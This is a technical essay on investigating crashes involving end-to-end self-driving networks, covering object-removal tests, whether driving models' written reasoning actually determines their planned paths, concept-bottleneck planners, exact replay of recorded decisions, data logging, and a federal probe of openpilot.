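An investigator would often rather ask about an object on the road than about a numbered feature. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do They See?* for Alpamayo 1, a driving model from NVIDIA. Alpamayo 1 is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and produces both text and a driving path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced it under its original name, which NVIDIA later changed (NVIDIA, *LLM Info*).

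Panda and colleagues took 210 crowded street scenes from the nuScenes dataset, outlined the objects in each and had an image tool remove them one at a time, filling the gap with plausible background. The model produces several paths for the same input, so they averaged these and measured how far the average moved:

AD = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̄′ₜ − p̄ₜ‖

Here p̄ₜ is the average position at moment *t* with the object in the image, and p̄′ₜ is the position without it.

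Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Traffic lights are small in the image, yet removing one moved the path more than removing a person or a car, which suggests that the model responds to more than size. Among the 119 lights whose colour the researchers could determine, removing a red one moved the path by 0.76 metres and a green one by 0.23.

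The results for individual objects are much less consistent than those for whole classes. The researchers ran the test three times with different random seeds, and only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank within their scene. Of those in the top three, about 40% stayed there. A tennis racket was the most influential object in one scene, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path. Panda and colleagues trust the patterns for whole classes but not the rankings of individual objects. This is a problem for crash investigators, who need to know about one particular object.

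Part of the instability may be chance, since the model's paths vary from run to run. An engineer using this method on a crash should first rerun the unedited image many times to measure how far the path moves when nothing has changed. The input as a whole was also unrealistic, even if the edited image was realistic, and this may have contributed to the instability. Alpamayo normally takes video from four cameras, but the researchers gave it a single still image from the front camera and set the others to zero.

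Their measurements inside the model suggest that a manufacturer would need to log more than one vector in Alpamayo. Its language component passes its results to a separate component that generates the path, and an obvious place to record is the last vector in the sequence before the handover. For about 17% of the removed objects, that vector hardly changed but the output changed more than usual, so the researchers infer that the influence took another route. One recording is enough in Gagvani and colleagues' planner because everything passes through one vector.

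Manalu and colleagues edited the images more carefully. They removed each object from every camera view and frame in which it appeared, and chose the editing tool by asking five people to rate the results. The chosen tool averaged 4.61 out of 5, and the other two averaged 3.65 and 3.40. They also discarded edits that left traces of the object, such as the red glow of a removed vehicle's tail light.

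Researchers removed the object that each model had named in its written reasoning. The new text no longer mentioned the object, but the path did not always match it. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 had proposed moving right because of a stopped truck, and after the edit it proposed moving left because of another vehicle. The path stayed about the same, so the truck evidently had not determined it. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but not a rate. Whether such text is useful as a record is a separate problem.

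Even if people rate the edited images as natural, a network may respond to traces of editing that people can't see. An easy check would be to use the same tool to repaint a patch of empty road. If the path moves about as much as it did when the tool erased a pedestrian, the engineer has measured the effect of the editing rather than the effect of removing the pedestrian.

### Applying the tests to one crash

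A result averaged over many scenes may not hold in a single case. Gagvani and colleagues tested each feature on the scenes where it was most active, up to 64 per feature. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all of its scenes. Their strongest feature for curvature had its usual effect in only 64% of its scenes, so an investigator who assumed it had that effect in a particular crash would have about a one in three chance of being wrong.

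It is better to run the tests on the crash recording itself, if someone can still run the same software on it. For example, engineers with a well-tested probe for "person" could also erase a person with a box from the video and compare the planned paths with and without that person.

| | Path changes without the person | Path stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe finds a person** | The software registered the person and responded, but too weakly or too late | The software registered the person, but the plan didn't depend on it |
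| **Probe finds no person** | The probe missed the information, or the editing changed something else | The software probably didn't register the person |

If the path stays the same, the two possible readings of the probe roughly correspond to a planning fault and a perception fault. A modular log would have shown directly which fault occurred. In an end-to-end network, telling them apart requires a good probe, a clean edit and enough repeated runs to rule out chance.

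If erasing a recorded result leaves the path unchanged, this is harder to interpret when the car did brake. If a pedestrian was crossing and the light was red, either might have been enough to stop the car, in which case erasing only one of the two results would not change the path. Engineers would have to erase each result separately and then both together.

For the car that drove on, investigators could also gradually raise the "person" value in the latent vector until the planner brakes. If a small increase is enough, the planner was close to braking. If no increase within the range found in ordinary driving has any effect, the planner was probably not using that value in this scene, and retraining the network to detect people more reliably might not have prevented the crash.

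## Written reasoning as a record

Some driving networks now write sentences explaining their actions as they drive, which people can read without the expertise needed to interpret a probe or a numbered feature. How much such a sentence proves depends on whether the network wrote it before the path, alongside it or afterwards, and the wording doesn't reveal which. If the second car in the opening example had written "Keep speed because the lane ahead is clear" just before it reached the person with the box, an investigator would be tempted to call this a perception failure without checking when the network wrote the sentence relative to the path.

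### Where the text comes from

A vision-language-action model cuts the camera images into patches and turns them into vectors called tokens. It places these in one sequence with tokens for the car's recent motion and any written instructions. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the sentence is complete. The model may generate the car's path the same way, as numbers or special codes, or a second network connected to the first may produce it.

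| When the network writes the text | Can the text affect the path? | What a log of the text can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Before the path, as input to the planner | Yes | Which statements the planner received |
| Alongside the path, from the same latent vectors | No | That the network had enough information to write the sentence |
| After the path | No | What account the software gave, and when |

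A planner that receives the written reasoning normally also receives latent vectors from the images. If the text includes "the lane ahead is clear" and the video shows a person, the planner received a false statement but may not have used it. A planner that received only the text would leave better evidence of what it acted on, but an instruction like "yield to the cyclist" omits nearly everything a car needs for steering.

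Text written alongside the path is a side output. In OmniDrive, for example, the planner doesn't receive the reasoning, so Manalu and colleagues left the model out of their experiments on edited text. If such text correctly mentions a pedestrian, it is about as informative as a successful probe. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that such text may explain an action after the fact without having determined it.

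An explanation written after a drive may draw on information the planner didn't have at the time, including the fact that the car crashed. If Tesla's engineers ask their model to explain a drive months later, the answer shows how the model describes an old recording.

Early explanations in driving research came from people. *Alpamayo-R1* describes BDD-X, which Kim and colleagues released in 2018, as a small set of human-written explanations of drivers' behaviour. A network trained on such sentences learns which reasons people consider appropriate for a manoeuvre, rather than how to report its own calculation. Waymo's EMMA, from 2024, generates language and driving plans in a single model, so the text can affect the planned path but doesn't necessarily do so.

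Some models don't fit the table neatly. ORION's planner receives a vector from the language model instead of its text. dVLM-AD fills in four fields (objects, explanation, intended behaviour and path) over repeated passes, so it may settle parts of the path before it finishes the explanation. An investigator can't assume that the network computed the fields in the order they appear in the log.

### Alpamayo's chain of causation

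NVIDIA's Alpamayo generates its text before passing it to the planner. Its developers wanted better training text than existing datasets offered. One sentence they criticised gave construction cones and a digger ahead as the reason for keeping speed, though these seem more like reasons to slow down. Other datasets explained decisions by events that had not happened yet, because the people or programs writing the explanations had access to the whole clip.

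NVIDIA's replacement, which it calls chain-of-causation data, follows a stricter procedure:

1. The labeller picks a moment of decision, usually half a second before the driver began to react.
2. Using only the two seconds of video before that moment, the labeller lists what could have influenced the driver, such as a crossing pedestrian or a red light.
3. Using the next six seconds, the labeller chooses what the driver did from a fixed list of seven speed decisions and eight steering decisions, with at most one of each.
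4. The labeller writes a short explanation linking the decision to items from the second step.

People check about a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 label the rest. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade the results with true-or-false questions, and the model's grades matched human grades 92% of the time. The structured sentences scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form sentences.

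The fixed list helps an investigator because it gives "yield" in the log an agreed definition. However, the labellers wrote the training sentences after the event, inferring a driver's reasons from what the driver did, even though the network later writes its own sentences before the path. Labellers also had to prefer the immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead rather than the red light at the front of the queue. A log entry that omits the red light is therefore not evidence that the network missed it.

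To produce the path, a smaller network called the action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps. With *o* for the images and recent motion and *c* for the text, each step is

aₜ₊₀.₁ = aₜ + 0.1 · v(aₜ, o, c)

where *v* is the correction that the expert computes. The result is 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature covering 6.4 seconds, which a standard formula for vehicle motion converts into positions.

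*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains how the written reasoning enters the calculation of the car's path. The language model stores vectors for every token at every layer, and each layer of the action expert draws on the vectors from the matching layer. These include vectors for the images, the car's motion, the prompt and the reasoning, so a pedestrian can affect the path through the word "pedestrian", through the image, or through both.

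The expert receives vectors that the language model computes for each word using everything earlier in the sequence, including the images, so the same sentence produces different vectors in different scenes. A log of the words is therefore an incomplete record even of what the text contributed.

### Rewarding agreement

After the imitation stage, NVIDIA trains Alpamayo with three rewards, which measure the quality of its reasoning (as scored by another large model), the agreement between its reasoning and its actions, and the quality of its path. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this training improved reasoning quality by 45% and agreement by 37%.

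A network rewarded for agreement between its text and its path can make the path follow the text, or it can fit the text to a path it would have produced anyway, so the reward doesn't guarantee that the path depends on the text. Agreement learned in training also may not fully carry over to driving. In training, the language model also writes the path as 128 codes, which make this kind of reinforcement learning easier, but on the road the car uses the action expert's path instead.

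Alpamayo seems to drive better because it learned to reason. Compared with a version that outputs only a path, it planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. But the benefit may come from generating explanations during training rather than while driving. PARA-Drive similarly kept the benefit of readable tasks after the car stopped computing them.

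The latest version, described in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), has 34 billion parameters and was trained on about 3.7 million chain-of-causation explanations. According to MarkTechPost's *NVIDIA Releases Alpamayo 2 Super*, it scored 79.2 on LingoQA, a test of answering questions about driving scenes. The closest of its six proposed paths was on average 0.91 metres from the human driver's. Neither score measures whether the model's written reasoning matches its path. Manufacturers are meant to use this model to train smaller ones for the car, and those could behave differently.

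In *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026), NVIDIA promotes Alpamayo 1.5's written explanations as a tool for "transparency and safety auditing". Outside researchers have tested the model.

### How researchers measure agreement

*dVLM-AD* compares text with a path by turning the path into words. For speed, a program compares the car's average speed in the first and last second of the path and labels it "stop", "accelerate", "decelerate" or "keep". For steering, it computes

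r = |y_N − y₁| / L

where the top line is how far the car moves sideways and *L* is the length of the path. A large *r* with little change of heading is a lane change, and a large change of heading is a turn. The agreement score is the share of cases in which these labels match the behaviour that the network wrote down.

Most driving is straight and steady, so a network could score well by always writing "keep speed" and producing a matching path. To discourage this, the researchers give less weight to inaccurate paths:

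w = 1 / (1 + max(0, e − 3.5) / 8)

Here *e* is the average distance in metres from the recorded path. A path 11.5 metres off counts half.

The measure catches obvious contradictions. At a city junction with stop signs, the comparison model VLM-AD output "come to stop" alongside a path that ran 22 metres ahead. The gaps between the printed points grew from 3.6 to 6.1 metres, so the car would have been speeding up.

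For a separate score, a language model compares the explanation with a list of objects. It grades, from 0 to 5, how many of the listed objects the explanation mentions, and then how many of the objects the explanation mentions or rules out are consistent with the list. The list seems to come from the same network. If so, an object that appears in both the list and the explanation but not in the scene would score full marks.

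Even perfect agreement between the text and the path doesn't show that the path depends on the text. If a program chose a path first and then described it accurately, the two would always match, but deleting the description would not change the driving.

### Changing the text and measuring the path

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST tested whether the paths computed by four models depend on the models' written reasoning. They let each model write its reasoning, changed the text, and had the model compute a new path with the same images and random seed. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the decision in it. To change the decision, they had a language model rewrite it, negated it with a template, or substituted one from another scene. For example, "nudge left" around a truck on the right became "nudge right" around a truck on the left.

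A model might react to any change of wording, so the researchers also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning. They subtracted its effect from the effect of each edit:

Δ = d_edit − d_paraphrase

where *d* is the average distance between the new path and the original. The table gives Δ in metres, with the effect of blanking the cameras for scale.

| Model | Deleted | Filler | From another scene | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
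|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended on having some text, but much less on its meaning. Changing the decision in ORION's text moved its path no more than paraphrasing the decision did. An investigator would therefore have little evidence that ORION's sentence gives the reason for its path.

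Alpamayo 1.5 gave nearly the opposite result. Deleting its reasoning had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, but all three ways of changing the decision moved the path by about half a metre or more. Perhaps the text repeats what the planner can already get from the images, so removing it makes no difference, while a false statement still changes the path. Testing deletion alone would have wrongly suggested that the text had no influence on the planner.

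Rewriting the text still had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, because reversing a nudge around a truck calls for a much smaller movement than losing all vision does. Safety and auditing also conflict when the text is wrong and the images are clear. A good planner should then ignore the text, which makes the logged sentence a poor record of why the car acted.

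The researchers also checked whether unedited text matched its path. When AutoVLA's text specified left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. The path matched the text in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's paths thus usually agreed with its text even though they depended little on the decision stated there. Alpamayo 1.5's paths depended more on the stated decision but agreed with it less often.

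I would not read the Alpamayo figures as proof that its sentences are wrong half the time.

The test measures only which side the path ends on. Many of Alpamayo's sentences describe small nudges, after which the car returns to its lane, and a bend in the road could easily affect the endpoint more than the nudge does. The typical endpoints for "left" and "right" differed by 1 centimetre in Alpamayo 1.5 and by 7 metres in AutoVLA on the first dataset, which suggests that AutoVLA was mostly describing turns. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could produce both the word "left" and the left turn.

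The results also don't settle whether NVIDIA's reward worked. The test used Alpamayo-R1 weights from before reinforcement learning, whereas Alpamayo 1.5 had been through it, so Alpamayo 1.5's greater sensitivity to meaning may be due to that training. But NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) also lists a newer language model, although Manalu and colleagues treat the training as the only difference between the two.

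The KAIST team describes an earlier study in which Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning. The models trained without it still planned well, and Song and colleagues proposed that the reasoning is a by-product. Their study tested whether learning to reason helps a model drive, while the KAIST team's edits test whether one finished model uses what it wrote.

Text that doesn't control the path may still help detect errors in it. According to The Brief's *Why self-driving AI fails when cameras fog up* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran Alpamayo through 1,996 scenarios with eight kinds of sensor corruption, and path errors rose sharply when its explanation changed. Fog could have disturbed the text and the path separately, so this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

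### What text adds to a log, and what it costs

Written reasoning can include things for which nobody defined a category in advance. For example, Alpamayo 1.5 can output that it is moving left to get clear of construction cones, and an engineer can then search a whole fleet's logs for "cones". Text also takes little storage. A twenty-word sentence takes about 120 bytes, so even ten sentences a second would need less than a sixth of the space of the 384-number vector discussed earlier.

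Generating text takes time, and *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* considers wordy reasoning too slow for real-time driving. Alpamayo-R1 keeps its text short and finishes all its computation in 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Other developers save time by having the network write out its reasoning only when needed. Their logs may contain no written reasoning for the moment of a crash, particularly if the network had treated a dangerous scene as routine.

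A sentence about an invented object reads as well as one about a real object. In a night scene in *dVLM-AD*, VLM-AD wrote that a stop sign was clearly visible, while dVLM-AD listed no signs or signals. At least one of them was wrong, and only the video could show which. False reasons are harder to catch, because the video may confirm every object in the sentence. For example, the text might name a cyclist who was in view when the car actually slowed for a shadow.

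### Concepts that the planner has to use

Engineers at Motional, a driverless-car company, and researchers at MIT published a system called CW-Net in *Nature* in September 2026. It uses a set of named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", instead of free text. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert CW-Net into the middle of an existing planner. It converts the planner's internal vectors into concepts, and the last stage has to use those concepts to choose the path.

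In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) says that the final stage acts only on the concepts. This makes the concepts a bottleneck, unlike Alpamayo's text, so the explanation is part of the computation. The team trained the system on 130 million labelled scenes and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov, who works at Motional, reports that its driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

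A real car running CW-Net kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator reasonably assumed that the cone was the cause. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped, and CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" although no vehicle was there. The display accurately reflected the planner's state, even though it was wrong about the road. A written explanation blaming the cone would have been more believable, but it would have led engineers to investigate the wrong fault.

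The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, which the safety driver attributed to the planner. CW-Net showed that the planner was not responding to the cyclist. It had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car. A log of the planner's concepts could show that the planner had failed, but explaining why the car stopped would require a record from the braking system.

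CW-Net is less flexible than text because its designers have to choose the concepts in advance. If they have no concept for a person carrying a large box, the log will not record that detail. Leakage is also a risk, since training CW-Net to imitate another planner rewards it for passing on whatever information that planner used. Engineers could test for this by checking whether the value for "close to cyclist" changes between scenes with the same cyclist at the same distance but different weather.

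## Recording enough to run the decision again

CW-Net's designers had to choose their concepts before the car drove, just as engineers choose the fields of a modular log in advance. With replay, engineers can choose what to examine after the drive. If a manufacturer keeps everything that went into a decision, an engineer can run the same software on it months later and read out any internal value, including ones nobody thought to log.

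Write *x*ₜ for the sensor data at moment *t*, *m*ₜ for whatever the software remembers from earlier moments, and θ for the weights. The car computes its planned path *a*ₜ and its next memory together:

(aₜ, mₜ₊₁) = F(xₜ, mₜ, θ)

*F* is a fixed calculation, so the same inputs should produce the same intermediate latent vectors and the same path. The manufacturer can therefore recompute the internal values for the few seconds that matter instead of storing them all, which by the earlier estimate would take about 340 gigabytes per camera per hour of driving.

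Engineers also need replay to run the network on an altered crash recording, such as one with a person erased from the video. Replay lets them recompute a fused network's vectors, but these are as unlabelled as the ones in the car.

### What a replay needs

| What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data as the network received it | Different cropping, scaling or compression gives the network a different picture |
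| Map, route instruction and the car's own speed | The network plans for another situation |
| Timing | The rerun may combine frames that the car never combined |
| Calibration (where each camera sits and points) | Objects shift in position |
| Memory carried over from earlier moments | The rerun starts without what the software had already registered |
| Random seeds | A network that starts from random numbers produces another path |
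| Exact weights | The engineer is testing a different network |
| Compiled code and hardware type | The same formula may round differently |

It is easy to overlook the need to record which video frames the model used, and when they were captured. The company comma.ai publishes openpilot, the software for the windscreen-mounted driver-assistance device it sells. According to the release note *openpilot 0.9.9*, the driving model runs 20 times a second but takes in only a subsample of the frames. A complete video file alone therefore doesn't show which frames went into a given plan. Choosing a neighbouring frame shifts the scene by 50 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h moves about 0.7 metres.

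Memory causes trouble at the start of a recording. Suppose the software keeps a running average,

mₜ₊₁ = 0.9 mₜ + 0.1 xₜ

and the engineer doesn't know its value when the recording begins. If she starts from zero, her error shrinks by a tenth with each frame and falls below 1% after 44 frames, or 2.2 seconds at 20 frames a second. She can let the software warm up on the early part of the recording and trust the later part.

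Warming up the network on earlier input works only if its memory fades. A tracker that marked a vehicle as parked a minute ago may keep that label until something changes it, and replaying a recording that starts later won't recreate it. Tesla's Elluswamy gave thirty seconds as an example of how much input the company's network handles. If a network uses that much, a 14-second recording can't exactly reproduce even the last decision before a crash. Saving a copy of the memory every few seconds would solve both problems.

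Random seeds take almost no space to store. Alpamayo's action expert refines only 128 random numbers into a path of 64 pairs. Without a record of those numbers, an engineer could generate a hundred paths from the crash scene and learn what the model tends to do there, but she couldn't be sure which internal values corresponded to the path the car followed.

### Why a rerun can differ

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with limited precision and round after every step. In 32-bit arithmetic,

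(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart. The second bracket should give −99,999,999, but the computer can't store that number and rounds it to −100,000,000, losing the 1.

The same effect occurs in a milder form with numbers of ordinary size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, whose sum can differ in its last binary digits depending on the order of addition. Higher precision reduces these differences but doesn't remove them.

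A network layer adds up thousands of products, and a graphics chip speeds this up by splitting the sum among processors and then combining the results. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the software chooses the split based on the size of its input, so the same sum can be added in a different order from one run to the next. A different order can change the result slightly, and the differences then spread through the later layers.

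For a planner that outputs a smooth path, the result might shift by less than a millimetre, too little to matter to an investigator. Tiny numerical differences matter more where the software makes a discrete choice. UniAD, for example, ignores a new object whose class score is below 0.4. If the score is 0.4000001 in the car and 0.3999999 in the rerun, the object is tracked in the car but not in the rerun, and the tracker's memory carries the difference into every later frame. Planners that choose the best of 50 scored paths can pick a different path when two scores nearly tie. A model that writes its reasoning can pick a different word, which then changes the rest of the sentence.

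### Exactly repeatable inference

Most work on making inference (running a trained network) exactly repeatable concerns language models on servers, which process many users' requests together in batches. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with showing, in September 2025, that changes in batch size are the main reason the same prompt gives different answers even when the model always picks the most likely word.

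The company rewrote the routines so that the order of addition doesn't depend on the batch, but this made them slower. After the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, adapted the routines, the overhead was still about 34%. With the same overhead, Alpamayo-R1's 99 milliseconds of computation would become about 133, and a car at 50 km/h would travel nearly half a metre further before it had a new plan.

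Other teams try to avoid most of that overhead. *LLM-42* runs the fast version first. For requests that need repeatable results, it then checks the output against a repeatable version and rolls back if the two disagree. *BlockLock* (2026) uses the standard routines but keeps the batch size and the way the chip divides the work constant, so that each run performs the same additions in the same order.

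A car suits this last approach better than a server does. The network always receives images of the same size from the same cameras, and its inputs aren't batched with other users' requests. Repeating a calculation on the same type of computer as the car's may therefore take fairly little computation, though these papers didn't test driving networks.

Rerunning the decision in the manufacturer's data centre is harder because the chips there differ from the one in the car. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) cites NVIDIA's documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural-network routines, which states that no routine is guaranteed to produce identical bits across chip designs. It also cites Pham and colleagues, who found that changing only the version of such libraries altered a network's accuracy on the same hardware.

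*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a method for handling differences between chips. An earlier method, LayerCast, calculates in 32 bits, which is slow and makes matching answers likely but not certain. ReproFuse fixes the entire order of addition based on the size of the problem, and the paper reports stronger repeatability than LayerCast with much less overhead.

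Integer arithmetic is another way to make results repeatable, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the space allotted to it. The *INT8* paper applies this to small ARM chips, which are closer to the computers in cars than data-centre chips are. After the addition, the software usually has to multiply the total by a scale factor and round it. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) describes how two programs can each give the same result on every run and still disagree with each other. It proposes restricting the scale factors to powers of two, which gives the programs fewer ways to differ because multiplying by a power of two only moves the binary point.

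The simplest solution may be for the manufacturer to keep a few computers of the model used in the car and run replays on them.

### Checking that the replay worked

An engineer can't know that a replay succeeded unless the car logged something to compare it with. The planned path is a weak check in the opening example, because a rerun that goes straight on matches the second car's log whether or not the network detected the person in the rerun.

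The 384-number vector in Gagvani and colleagues' planner would be a much better checkpoint, and it takes little space to store. If the recomputed vectors closely match the logged ones throughout, the engineer has good reason to trust the values she recomputes earlier in the network. If they start to differ two seconds before impact, she can start looking there for the missing input.

### Storing the sensor data

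The large expense is the video. Assume a car with eight cameras, each producing 1280 × 960 pixels at 36 frames a second and 12 bits a pixel. This is an invented rig for the sake of the calculation, not any maker's specification. It produces

8 × 1280 × 960 × 36 × 12 ÷ 8 ≈ 531 million bytes a second

That comes to 7.4 gigabytes for 14 seconds, or about 1.9 terabytes an hour. Waymo describes its development data in exabytes, and one exabyte would hold about 520,000 hours of recordings from this rig. A robotaxi can unload its data at a depot every night, but a private car has to store the data or send it over a mobile connection.

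Compression greatly reduces the amount of data. A copy of openpilot's test code published by Qodo, a maker of software-testing tools, gives an expected size of about 2.5 megabytes for two seconds of full-resolution video from one camera. At that rate, eight streams would produce around 10 megabytes a second, or 140 megabytes in 14 seconds. This is only a rough guide, because the invented rig has different cameras and a different frame rate.

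Video compression at this level saves space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice is gone. The network in the car received the frames before compression, so an engineer who replays the compressed file gives the network slightly different pictures. The difference usually won't matter, but it matters most when a small, dim object is at the edge of what the network can detect, such as a person in dark clothing on an unlit road. Investigators tend to be working with scenes like these.

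A manufacturer can keep uncompressed frames for the last few seconds and compressed video for the rest of the drive. It can also save the images after the software has shrunk them for the network. If the network receives them at half the width and half the height, the invented rig's rate falls to 133 megabytes a second without any loss for replay. People reviewing a crash would then also want sharper video to check whether a person was visible in the scene, because the shrunken images show only what the network received.

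### Saving on a trigger

Most cars can't store 1.9 terabytes an hour, so a manufacturer may have the car continuously record over its oldest data and save a clip when triggered by an event such as an airbag deploying, a sudden deceleration or a driver grabbing the wheel. One version of the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a recorder that covers the 30 seconds before a collision, but requires technical information about the sensors rather than raw video.

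Triggers miss events that the car did not detect and the driver did not notice. If a car passes 20 centimetres from a cyclist without slowing, there is no airbag signal or hard braking to activate a trigger. If the car also failed to perceive the cyclist, its log contains no object whose distance a program could check. The manufacturer then loses the recording of a failure it could have learned from without anyone being hurt.

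Makers differ widely in what their cars do after the trigger. Tesla's cars automatically send a collision snapshot to the company's servers, and according to Electrek, the company generally learns of a crash within minutes. Ford had data connections to its cars for evaluating its BlueCruise driver-assistance system but hadn't designed them to send crash data. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, which cites the NTSB's findings, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of one in Philadelphia when federal investigators called after a month. If a car can still be driven after a crash and records over its old data, it may lose everything an engineer would need within a month.

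### What openpilot records

Few carmakers publish what their cars store, but comma.ai documents what its driving software, openpilot, records. The driving model takes camera images and outputs a predicted path and other features of the road. According to the company's page *Logging*, openpilot records each drive from ignition on to ignition off in one-minute segments. Each segment contains every message that openpilot's programs sent one another, along with video from a road camera, a wide road camera and a driver-facing camera.

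The logged messages include the driving model's outputs, the car's reported speed and steering, and the commands that openpilot sent to the car. They don't include latent vectors that stay inside the model, because the software logs only the data that programs send to each other. To recover the internal values, someone has to run the model on the video.

openpilot also produces a thinned-out log and a low-resolution video, which comma.ai considers small enough to "store forever". The low-resolution video takes about 65 kilobytes a second, or 234 megabytes an hour, by the sizes in the test code. An investigator could use it to see that a stopped vehicle was in the lane, but hardly for an exact rerun of the model.

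Two of the company's tools have "replay" in their names but do different things. The one described on the page *Replay driving data* republishes the logged messages in order, as though openpilot were running. A developer can watch the drive again on the normal display, but the tool doesn't recompute any decisions, so it can't show anything that isn't in the log.

*Process replay* describes the other tool, which recomputes the output. The tool feeds a recorded segment into one program at a time and compares the output with a stored reference. The test includes one segment for each make of car. If the output differs, the developer has either introduced a fault or changed the behaviour on purpose. If the change was deliberate, she updates the reference.

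Developers can configure the test to ignore certain fields and, according to Qodo's summary of the code, to accept differences within a set tolerance. The image-processing test is stricter. It compares hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the output changes. This test has separate settings for a desktop computer and for the device in the car.

This is a good model for what a manufacturer could do before every update, and anyone can inspect it. A passing test shows that the new version behaves like the old one on these segments, but the old one may have been wrong. The documented list of tested programs is old, and it includes the planner, the radar program and the steering and speed controller, but not the driving network, which is harder to repeat.

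### The federal investigation of openpilot

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 30,000 comma devices and the openpilot software they run. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the cars hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane, and that the crashes injured eleven other people. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" those vehicles. That description covers both perception and planning faults, and replay might help to distinguish them.

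Before rerunning a decision, investigators have to establish whether the system or the human was driving. NHTSA has confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", which may not mean all five. According to TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes*, the agency plans to "obtain data to verify system status for each incident".

A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), explains why a powered-on device is little evidence of what openpilot was controlling. Openpilot controls both steering and speed on some cars, but on others it only keeps the car in its lane, while the factory cruise control handles following distance and braking. If one of those cars failed to brake for a stopped vehicle, even a perfect replay of openpilot would examine the wrong software. A logged braking command from openpilot also doesn't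 prove that the car received it, because a separate safety processor can block commands.

The software version is uncertain too. In February 2026 a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit a stopped police car that had its emergency lights on, and two back-seat passengers died. comma.ai reported that the device appeared to be running third-party software. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) identifies that software as FrogPilot, a modified version of openpilot that other developers maintain, and reports that NHTSA suspects modified versions in some of the other crashes.

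Because openpilot's code is open, outsiders can run it without the manufacturer's help, which is impossible with Tesla's or Waymo's. But owners can also install versions that comma.ai never tested and may not have kept. An investigator who ran the official release on the Louisiana video could therefore find no error even if the version in the car had made one. NHTSA hasn't yet concluded that any of the software was defective.

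### What would have happened otherwise

Reproducing a decision shows what the software computed from the data it had. People usually want to know more, such as whether a newer version would have avoided a crash. Engineers can use a recording to test this only up to the moment when the newer version would have driven differently.

Uber's test of its later software on the Tempe data shows the limits of replaying a recording. The recording supports the claim that the new version recognised the pedestrian in time, because both versions would have received the same sensor readings up to that point. Once the new version brakes, the recorded readings no longer match what the car's sensors would detect. If the car slowed at 5 m/s², it would be 2.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 10 metres behind after two.

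Road users in a replay also don't react to what the new software does. Waymo compares replaying recorded data, known as open-loop simulation, to stepping into a video in which the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". A driver who braked because the recorded car swerved will brake in the replay even if the new software doesn't swerve. In closed-loop simulation, a program moves the car according to the software's actions, generates new sensor data from the new position and makes the simulated road users react.

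The difference affects testing as well as crash investigation. *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) repeated and extended earlier comparisons between testing a model on recorded data and testing it while it drives. Using recorded data is much cheaper and faster, but the earlier comparisons had found that it can miss failures that appear only when the model drives. For example, a one-degree steering error that looks harmless in a single frame leaves the car slightly off-centre in the next, and a model that has rarely practised recovering from that position may then make a larger error.

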